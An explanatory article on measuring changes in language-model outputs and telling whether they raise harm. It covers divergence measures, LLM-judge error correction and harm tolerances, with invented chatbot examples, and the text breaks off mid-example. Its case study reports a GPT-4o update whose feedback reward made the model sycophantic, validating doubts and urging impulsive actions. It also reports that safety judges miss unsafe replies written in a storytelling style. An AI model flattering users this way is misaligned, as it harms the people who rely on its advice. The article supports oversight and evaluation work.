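# How to tell whether a change in a language model's outputs matters for safety or compliance

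## Output distributions, shifts and harm

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. The companies that run these models often retrain them, compress them to save money, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or move them to other hardware. Any of these changes can alter what users read. Some effects are cosmetic, others put people at risk, and a few may oblige the company to inform a regulator or repeat a safety evaluation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that detected changes as small as a single step of further training, but detecting a change does not establish whether it leaves anyone worse off.

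### How a model's probabilities make up its replies

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or single characters, depending on how the developer chose to split text, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token.

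The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. Suppose the model gives "Call" a probability of 0.5 as the opening word, then gives "an" 0.8 once "Call" is in place, then gives "ambulance" 0.9. A reply that opens "Call an ambulance" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a reply of L tokens the general rule, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as the core of language modelling, is

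p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

where the bar means "given". A long reply multiplies hundreds of numbers below 1, so any exact wording is wildly improbable. Useful statements therefore concern sets of replies, such as all those that recommend an ambulance in whatever words.

The output distribution for a prompt is the complete list of possible replies with their probabilities. The list is far too long to write down, so researchers draw samples from it instead.

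The output distribution of a whole service is an average over many different prompts, so it depends on which prompts the service receives and how often. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines its comparison of two models over a stated mix of prompts. Its main experiments use 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and cut replies off at 50 tokens. If two models look identical on that mix, that is very little evidence about how they would answer a question about chest pain.

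The mix matters just as much for harm. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, took the rates at which the model Claude 3 Haiku refused two kinds of test request: 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate or toxicity. They then weighted the failures by how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where self-harm makes up about 5 requests in 10,000 and hate or toxicity about 14. The result is roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 and 7 unrefused hate or toxicity requests. A gap of about two to one on the benchmark becomes about six to one in use, with the model unchanged. (An unrefused request need not produce a harmful reply, so these are rates of exposure at most.)

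### What causes a shift

The old model is the version that someone has already accepted, and the new model is the version being compared with it. A shift is any difference between their output distributions on the same prompts. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the causes of shifts by where in the deployed system they arise.

Some causes alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer may release a newly trained model or fine-tune the existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer may also compress the model through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, pruning, which deletes some of them, or distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The effects of such changes are hard to confine to one task. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an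 open model from Meta, on computer code, their test could detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs, a task unrelated to that training.

A model's outputs can also change when its weights do not. A provider can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions), swap the classifier that filters replies, change which documents the system retrieves, or route some requests to a different model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in April 2026, the company tried to make its coding product less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after shipping it. Chauvin and colleagues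 recount three more serious incidents in 2025, in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The operator blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The infrastructure that runs a model can also shift its outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one such shift to a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers, which occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply.

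Users often don't learn of these changes. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface other software uses to send prompts. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering is the one in the company's safety report. The model name in the API is weak evidence of which model is answering. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. One person scored the companies, though a co-author then audited the evidence behind each score.

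External measurements support this concern. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 had a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had released. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Neither result shows that any user was harmed. Even an unchanged model's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and one request can affect the calculations for another.

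### From a changed probability to an injured person

A shift in a model's output distribution can harm people through a series of steps. The probabilities change, and then the replies that users receive change. Some of those replies are harmful outputs, meaning that they meet a written definition of the harm in question. Some people who read them act on them, and some of those who act suffer injury, loss or a violation of their rights, which is outcome-level harm. The harm rate measures an intermediate step: the share of replies on a stated mix of prompts that are harmful outputs. The effect of a shift can shrink or grow at each step.

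How much a change in token probabilities affects a model's replies depends heavily on the temperature. At temperature zero, a change doesn't alter any reply if the most probable token stays the same at every step. When tokens are drawn at random, small changes can compound. If every token in a 200-token reply becomes 1% less probable in relative terms, the probability of that exact reply falls to about 13% of its old value (0.99^200). Much of the lost probability may go to paraphrases that give the same advice.

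How much a model's replies appear to change is not a reliable guide to how much harm the change will do. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A stray token need not ruin an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company expected to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce in advance. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. In wide use, however, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company's early assessment was that several modifications, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

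How many people see a harmful output depends on things outside the model. One of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in early August. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The harm was also concentrated among certain users, because anyone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

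Two models with equal failure rates can differ greatly in potential harm if one is used far more than the other. Yu and colleagues estimated such a difference in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, two models each gave replies below the required standard 12.5% of the time. The researchers weighted these results by estimated platform share (59% against 3%), severity and how far the replies fell short. The resulting burden of potential harm from one model was about 14 times that from the other. The inputs are rough proxies and nobody observed an injury, but the direction of the difference is hard to dispute.

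The remaining steps between an output and harm depend on people. A reader may ignore bad advice, or a relative may call an ambulance despite it. The way people use a model also changes over time. OpenAI remarked that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. When use changes like this, a reply that once did little harm can do more, even if the model hasn't changed.

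### An invented example with two updates

A hypothetical health chatbot illustrates the difference between a shift in outputs and harm. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 1,000 of them describe emergency symptoms. The old model wrongly advises the user to wait in 2% of those 1,000 conversations, which amounts to 20 harmful outputs a day.

The company considers two updates. The restyled update opens every reply with a greeting the old model never used but leaves the advice unchanged. The harmful update keeps the old style but raises the rate of wrong advice on emergency prompts from 2% to 6%.

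One common measure of a shift is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of replies. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the restyled update, all of the new model's replies begin with the new greeting and none of the old model's do, so total variation is 1. In the harmful update, the probability of a conversation in which the chatbot wrongly tells someone with emergency symptoms to wait rises from 20 in a million to 60 in a million. If nothing else changes, total variation over all conversations is 40 in a million, or 0.00004.

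| Invented health chatbot | Old model | Restyled update | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation from the old model, all conversations | 0 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Total variation from the old model, emergency prompts only | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Wrong advice to wait, emergency prompts | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Harmful outputs per day | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The update with the largest possible total variation leaves the harm rate unchanged, while an update with a total variation 25,000 times smaller triples it. The prompt mix accounts for part of this. On emergency prompts alone, the harmful update has a total variation of 0.04, a thousand times the figure for all conversations, and on a test set without emergencies the figure would be zero. The rest comes from the measure itself, which gives a changed greeting the same weight as a changed instruction to a person with chest pain. It also doesn't distinguish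 improvements from regressions. An update that cut wrong advice in emergencies from 2% to zero would score 0.00002 across all conversations, the same as one that doubled it to 4%.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People who compare an old model with a new one may want to know whether anything has changed, whether harm has become more likely, or whether the change triggers a duty. These questions can have different answers, as the restyled update shows.

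Whether a model's outputs have changed depends only on the two output distributions. The tests of Gao and colleagues and of Chauvin and colleagues check for such a change. Their results are useful to a researcher who needs an experiment to be repeatable, or to a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

Telling whether harm has become more likely requires a definition of the harm and a way to score replies against it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) partly meet this need in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They score each reply between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, then compare the old and new models' distributions of scores rather than the text itself. The auditor can set a tolerance, and the test raises an alarm only when the distance between the two distributions exceeds it. They suggest that a company checking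 its own work in progress might choose a loose tolerance, while a regulator checking that a certified model has stayed the same might choose a strict one. If the scored behaviour were wrong emergency advice, the restyled update would show a distance of zero. But their distance, like total variation, is the same for an improvement as for an equally large deterioration, so when the test raises an alarm, someone still has to check which way the scores moved.

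Whether the change triggers a duty depends on a law, a contract or a company's own policy, and the duty may depend on facts other than harm. Abraham and Bucknall note that current frameworks use the terms "material" or "substantial" change but rarely tie them to a threshold in behaviour. They propose three triggers. A large enough change in capabilities or in refusals on a fixed safety test would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in replies across a large set of prompts would require an update to the documentation. Replacing a component, such as the system prompt or a classifier, would require a logged disclosure even if replies had not changed. They call their numerical thresholds illustrative.

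For the invented chatbot, the scheme would flag the restyled update immediately if the company had made it by editing the system prompt. If the harmful update came from fine-tuning, it could stay below a drift threshold set on ordinary conversations. It would then trigger re-evaluation only if the safety test included enough emergencies to reveal the harm.

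## Choosing the harm, the scoring rule and the tolerance before measuring

A safety test can detect only the harms its designers looked for, and small choices about scoring can determine the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models under a plan registered in advance. Replacing the study's language-model judge with a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. A company that picks its scoring rule after seeing the results can get the answer it hoped for, perhaps without noticing.

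The company behind the invented health chatbot should therefore settle six things, in this order, before it generates any replies from the new model:

1. Write down what counts as a harmful output.
2. Pick the slices, meaning the subsets of prompts or users in which that output can occur.
3. Assign severity levels.
4. Choose the scoring rule: the human, classifier or model judge that decides whether a reply counts as harmful.
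5. Check the scoring rule against human labels and estimate its error rates.
6. Fix the tolerance, the largest increase in the harm rate that the company will accept.

### What counts as a harmful output

The example so far counts only responses that advise someone with emergency symptoms to wait. That definition misses harmful refusals. A new model that answered every emergency with "I can't give medical advice" would have a harm count of zero, but a user with chest pain would still not be told to call an ambulance.

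Omissions of this kind are common. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, most of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Omission was also the most frequent type of harm in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), at 44.5% of the harmful replies from individual models. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions and harmful advice separately. The six models it tested had average omission scores between 0.79 and 2.28, while four of them scored below 0.5 for harmful advice.

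A better definition for the chatbot is any reply to a user with emergency symptoms that fails to tell them to seek emergency care now. (The 2% figure survives if the old model never refuses or changes the subject in an emergency, which the example can simply assume.)

### A harm that nobody scored: GPT-4o in April 2025

A written definition achieves little unless an evaluation applies it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users to please them). A GPT-4o update still made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and later explained how its checks had missed the problem.

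OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write replies that a set of reward signals rates highly. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. The memory feature also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

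The offline evaluations that had looked good used fixed sets of test prompts on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The small group of users who seemed to like the new version were in an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But the model's training had rewarded thumbs ratings, among other things, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the reward was sensible.

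Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The company had to weigh a few people's unease against positive numbers, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

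The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to act on qualitative warnings even when A/B results look good.

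Neither statement gives a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can say how large the shift was. A sycophancy evaluation might also have missed it. Still, even a crude score with a fixed tolerance would have given the testers a measurement, as well as a feeling, to weigh against the A/B results.

### Slices, and harms that no single reply contains

The obvious slice for the chatbot is emergency prompts. The company should split these prompts further by anything likely to change the advice, such as the user's language or how they describe the problem. Gringras cites an *IatroBench* result in which all five models tested gave less information about the same clinical case when the question was presented as a patient's rather than a physician's.

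Some harms appear only when slices are compared with each other. In the preprint *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) argue that OpenAI's models came to score lower on toxicity but still treated women and men unequally in ways those scores miss. They gave 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, unfinished sentences such as "Women can" and "Men can", and collected 450,000 completions. Topics built around rape were concentrated in the older models' completions about women and were gone by GPT-4. GPT-5's output scored low on toxicity, but without a system prompt, 701 of its 10,000 completions about men named breast cancer, compared with none of its 10,000 about women. Three classifiers rated the main group of these completions as non-toxic.

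The preprint also tracks two gaps between women and men across the 15 models. The gap in scores from REGARD, a classifier of attitudes towards a group, tended to be wider in newer models (rank correlation 0.55, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.81). The gap in scores from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, showed no clear trend with release date. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

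Wyer and her co-authors don't claim that safety training caused the pattern, because training data, instruction tuning, filters and model size all changed between generations. They also note that GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, which distorts the comparison, and that the prompts were artificial, so the results don't measure rates in ordinary use. A one-line system prompt also shrank several of the asymmetries.

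Their human audit is evidence against the stronger reading of the title. The annotators flagged none of the 23 breast-cancer completions they saw as demeaning or stereotyping, which Wyer and colleagues take to mean that the harm lies in the distribution and not in any one reply. The annotators also looked at completions that a sexism classifier had flagged and Detoxify had passed. They agreed with the sexism classifier on 77% of these from GPT-2, but on none from GPT-4 and 8% from GPT-5 without a system prompt. On that evidence, individual replies did improve. The breast-cancer result may also arise because people often need to be told that men can get breast cancer, but not that women can.

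Even if the example is weak, a rule that scores each reply separately can't detect an imbalance between groups. If the chatbot's owner cares about such imbalances, the owner has to define the harm as a difference between groups, for instance between the rates of wrong advice to women and to men who describe the same symptoms.

### Assigning severity

Two wrong replies can cause very different amounts of harm if the user believes them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a World Health Organization scale that classes harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Severe harm includes cases where the patient needs a life-saving or other major intervention.

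Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, built a four-level scale for a different problem. They fine-tuned models to judge when differences between demographic groups are relevant, and found that some of the explanations became more harmful as the answers became more accurate. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and flagged a pair of responses when the toxicity score rose by more than 0.01, a threshold chosen using human-labelled cases. A model judge then confirmed each case and graded it from mild to extreme. Their "severe" level includes explanations that normalise bias. The two scales share some labels, but the harms they grade have little in common, so weights chosen for one would be meaningless on the other.

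Suppose a third invented update cuts the chatbot's harmful outputs from 20 a day to 16. The old model produced 15 outputs a day that would cause mild harm if the user followed them and 5 that would cause severe harm. The new model produces 6 mild and 10 severe. With a weight of 1 for mild and 10 for severe, the weighted total rises from 65 to 106, even though the count fell. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, but the new model is worse for any severe weight above 1.8.

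That kind of break-even figure is worth reporting because severity labels are unreliable. In the ophthalmology study, agreement between raters was 0.599 on whether a reply was harmful but only 0.369 on how severe the harm was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is probably safest to publish the count at each severity level and set a separate tolerance for the most severe level.

### Choosing a scoring rule and validating it

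Human experts are the most credible judges but also the slowest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest replaced most human labelling with a language model. The paper reports that labelling became about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with comparable decision quality.

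A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it catches. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes, and 1 minus specificity is its false-flag rate. Judges vary a lot on both. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three of its model judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, in one case by up to twenty to one, while another judge made more false flags than misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 that assessed live transaction agents. The judge reported no defects on one dataset, but that result was almost no evidence of how many there were.

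To estimate both of the judge's error rates, people have to label replies it passed as well as those it flagged, because reviewing only the flagged replies won't show what it missed. Dobi and colleagues compare the model's measurements with majority votes of three human labels and release a metric only if the discrepancy is within limits set in advance. They draw the validation sample the same way as the main sample, because a sample chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates.

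The wording of the definition needs to be frozen along with the judge. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies without changing their meaning. With Claude Haiku as the judge, this flipped 3.6% more verdicts than rerunning it with the original wording did.

If the judge returns a probability, someone also has to choose a cut-off, and one that only just meets its target on the validation sample will probably miss it on new data. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested models that choose among written options and report how confident they are. Cut-offs picked to reach a target accuracy on the sample missed that target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a procedure that added a statistical margin missed it in none. For one commercial model, a cut-off set on English data met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other locales, so a multilingual chatbot needs human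 labels in each of its main languages.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a good judge can hide a rare harm. Suppose the chatbot's judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. The rate it reports is

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate).

| Invented health chatbot | Old model, true | Old model, apparent | Harmful update, true | Harmful update, apparent |
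|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations, per 100,000 | 2 | 102 | 6 | 105 |
| Emergency prompts only | 2% | 1.9% | 6% | 5.5% |

Across all conversations, a tripling of harm shows up as a rise of about 3% in measured harm, because roughly 100 of every 102 flags are false. On emergency prompts, the same judge gives nearly the right answer. Dobi and colleagues make the general point that false flags matter far more than misses when violations are rare.

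Rearranging the formula gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after the 1978 paper that proposed it:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate).

For the old model this gives (101.8 − 100) / 0.899, or 2 per 100,000, as it should. In practice people must estimate the error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled replies narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. The formula also shows that if the harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-flag rate, so most of the labelled replies should be harmless ones.

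The correction is impractical across all of the chatbot's traffic, because people would have to label about ten million harmless replies to reduce the standard error of the false-flag rate to 1 per 100,000. On emergency prompts, a thousand such labels give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is small enough to judge a rise of 1 percentage point. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the correction is barely necessary for the chatbot's emergency figures.

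The correction also fails when the apparent rate is below the false-flag rate, because it gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to match similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs, which is compatible with a false-flag rate from about 1% to 9%. That range is too wide to determine whether wrong advice had risen from 2% to 3%.

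### When the new model's style changes the judge's errors

Everything above assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. A new model often writes in a different style, and style affects judges' verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model replies in a storytelling style, which had virtually no effect on human judgments of whether they were safe. The share of unsafe replies that three safety judges missed rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested surface features such as apologies, citations and length, and concluded that language models used as safety judges are not robust to them.

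Suppose a hypothetical update raises the rate of wrong advice on emergency prompts from 2% to 3.5% and also introduces a narrative style that cuts the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 66%. If the company corrects the new result using the judge's old error rates, it will estimate a rate of 2.6%, which is a rise of 0.6 points instead of the true 1.5.

Errors in real comparisons can be much larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers and moderately good on Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer wrongly ruled out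 a Gemma lead, but it ran from −64 to +53. A different estimator, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's scores, got the direction right but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

Two versions of one chatbot are likely to be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the errors may be milder, but the company can't assume so. It should have people label a fresh sample of replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. A difference near zero is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, the difference looked acceptable, yet the shared correction still produced a 9-point gap between models that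 were practically tied.

### Setting the tolerance

The most defensible tolerance starts from a harm budget, the number of extra harmful outputs that the company is prepared to take responsibility for. Suppose the chatbot's owner sets it at 10 a day. With 1,000 emergency conversations a day, the tolerance is 10 / 1,000, or 1 percentage point, on emergency prompts and 1 per 100,000 over all conversations. The new model may give wrong advice in at most 3% of emergencies, and the non-inferiority test will later check whether the data rule out a higher rate. If emergencies double to 2,000 a day, the same budget gives a tolerance of only half a percentage point on emergency prompts.

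The arithmetic is easy, but choosing a budget of 10 is difficult. The choice depends on how much the update benefits everyone else and on how many harmful outputs lead to actual injuries, which has to be estimated separately. Setting a budget at least makes someone take responsibility for the number.

Other methods avoid that discomfort, but they don't base the tolerance on harm. One is to allow some multiple of the noise floor, the divergence between two runs of the same unchanged model. This helps to establish whether a change is real, but not whether it is harmful. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that repeating a run flipped 6.8% of one judge's verdicts and 0.7% of another's. A tolerance of twice the noise would therefore be about ten times looser with the first judge, for reasons unrelated to patients. Pinterest's alerts have a similar weakness as a model for tolerances,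 since they fire when a weekly change exceeds the smallest effect the sample can reliably detect, which depends partly on how much labelling the company pays for.

A company can also measure the distance to a variant it already knows to be acceptable, such as an earlier release with a good record, provided that the record is real and covers the same harm. Almost anything looks acceptable when compared with a bad reference. In *First, do NOHARM*, doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models. Every model did better than doing nothing, but that alone would not justify approving one for use.

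The tolerance can also be set by convention. Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, and Brom used 2 points to judge the effect of typing errors on accuracy. A familiar round number has the advantage of being hard to manipulate, but how much harm it allows depends on the slice of conversations it applies to. For the chatbot, 2 points on emergency prompts is 20 extra harmful outputs a day, double the current number. On all conversations, 2 points is 20,000 a day, which is more than the 1,000 daily conversations that involve emergencies, so no update could fail.

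However the company sets its tolerance, it should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as the latest release. If it compared updates only with the latest release, five in a row could each be just under one percentage point worse and still pass, together raising wrong advice from 2% to nearly 7% of emergencies.

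## Measuring the shift and checking that it is real

Once the company has decided what counts as harm, it can generate replies from both models and compare them. The harm rate matters most, but it covers only the harms that someone thought to score. Measuring the overall shift in outputs doesn't require a judge, and it can reveal changes nobody anticipated.

### Six numbers for one small shift

Suppose the health chatbot has only three possible replies to an emergency prompt: call an ambulance now, go to the emergency department now, or wait until tomorrow. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The harmful update moves 0.04 of probability from the ambulance reply to the reply to wait, which triples the harm rate, as before. A harmless update moves the same 0.04 from the ambulance reply to the emergency department reply.

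Write P(y) for the old model's probability of reply y, Q(y) for the new model's, and Σ for a sum over all replies. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

For the harmful update this is ½ × (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.04. The harmless update gives the same answer.

KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)].

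For the harmful update, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.66) + 0 + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.06), or 0.019 nats. Swapping the models gives KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.027 nats. KL(P ‖ Q) averages over the old model's replies and is large when the new model has almost stopped giving some of them. KL(Q ‖ P) averages over the new model's replies and is large when some of them were very rare before, which is usually the greater worry for safety. If the old model had never advised waiting, KL(Q ‖ P) would be infinite, while KL(P ‖ Q) would still be small.

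Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each model with the midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

Here M is (0.68, 0.28, 0.04), and the result is ½ × 0.0064 + ½ × 0.0046 = 0.0055. The order of the models makes no difference, and the value can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance between the replies:

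W(P, Q) = min Σ γ(y, z) d(y, z),

where γ(y, z) is the probability moved from reply y to reply z. Someone has to choose the distances d. If the two emergency replies are 1 apart and each is 10 from the advice to wait, the harmful update costs 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 and the harmless one costs 0.04. If all replies are 1 apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two replies are. It compares the similarity of replies from the same model with the similarity of replies from different models:

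MMD(P, Q) = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z),

where y and y′ come from the old model, z and z′ come from the new one, and E means the average. Gao and colleagues define it this way, though many texts take the square root. Suppose k is 1 for identical replies, 0.9 for the two emergency replies and 0 for any other pair. The harmful update then scores 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032. For the harmless update, the similarity between the replies removes 2 × 0.9 × 0.04², leaving 0.00032.

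| Invented three-reply example | Harmful update | Harmless update |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL, old to new | 0.019 | 0.0038 |
| KL, new to old | 0.027 | 0.0039 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0055 | 0.00096 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| MMD | 0.0032 | 0.00032 |

The KL and Jensen-Shannon figures are larger for the harmful update because the advice to wait was rare, not because it is dangerous. A harmless reply that rose from 2% to 6% would produce figures just as high. Wasserstein distance and MMD separate the two updates because the invented distances and similarities already define waiting as very different from seeking help. Whoever chooses those values should state that they reflect a judgement about severity.

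*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to compare distributions and classes total variation and Wasserstein distance as metrics. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, so the total variation between versions 1 and 3 of a model can't exceed the sum of the total variation between versions 1 and 2 and between versions 2 and 3. KL divergence doesn't obey this inequality, which makes it a poor choice for adding up the effects of successive updates.

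The choice of measure also depends on the tester's access to the models. A tester who has both sets of weights can sample replies from the old model, compute their probabilities under both models and average the log ratios, which estimates KL(P ‖ Q) for whole replies. Some APIs return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is enough to compare next-token probabilities approximately. If only text is available, the practical options are Wasserstein distance, MMD, or total variation between categories of reply. Counting exact replies doesn't work, because two samples of long replies from the same model may have none in common, which would give an estimated total variation of 1.

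### Tokens, whole replies or scores

Comparing next-token probabilities is the cheapest test to run and can be very sensitive. The KL divergence between whole replies is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over text that the first model writes. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore becomes 0.2 nats over 200 tokens. A test of only the first token misses changes that appear only later in the reply. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which could leave the first token's probabilities unchanged.

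A comparison of whole texts includes those later effects, but its units and method need checking. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) computed the probabilities that many models gave to the same 10,000 texts. They estimated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across texts, of the difference between the models' log-probabilities. The median was 0.44 bits per byte after 8-bit quantization, 0.40 after fine-tuning, and 2.2 between randomly paired models of any type. The estimate relies on an approximation and on text that neither model wrote, so it isn't comparable with an average next-token KL.

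The third option is to score every reply and compare the distributions of scores. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) scored text for features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. It compared models with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found that simple features could tell models apart. Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The paper describes the Bonferroni correction, which limits this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

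For the chatbot, the most relevant score is whether a reply is a harmful output. The total variation between the two score distributions is then the change in the harm rate, which is 0.04 for the harmful update on emergency prompts.

### A permutation test by hand

Samples from the new and old models will almost always differ somewhat. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce if both models had the same distribution. The permutation test is popular because it works with any of the measures above.

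Suppose four replies from the old model contain 10, 12, 13 and 15 words, and four from the new model contain 16, 18, 19 and 21. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the difference of interest. The average lengths are 12.5 and 18.5, a difference of 6.
2. Put all eight replies in one pool and ignore which model wrote them.
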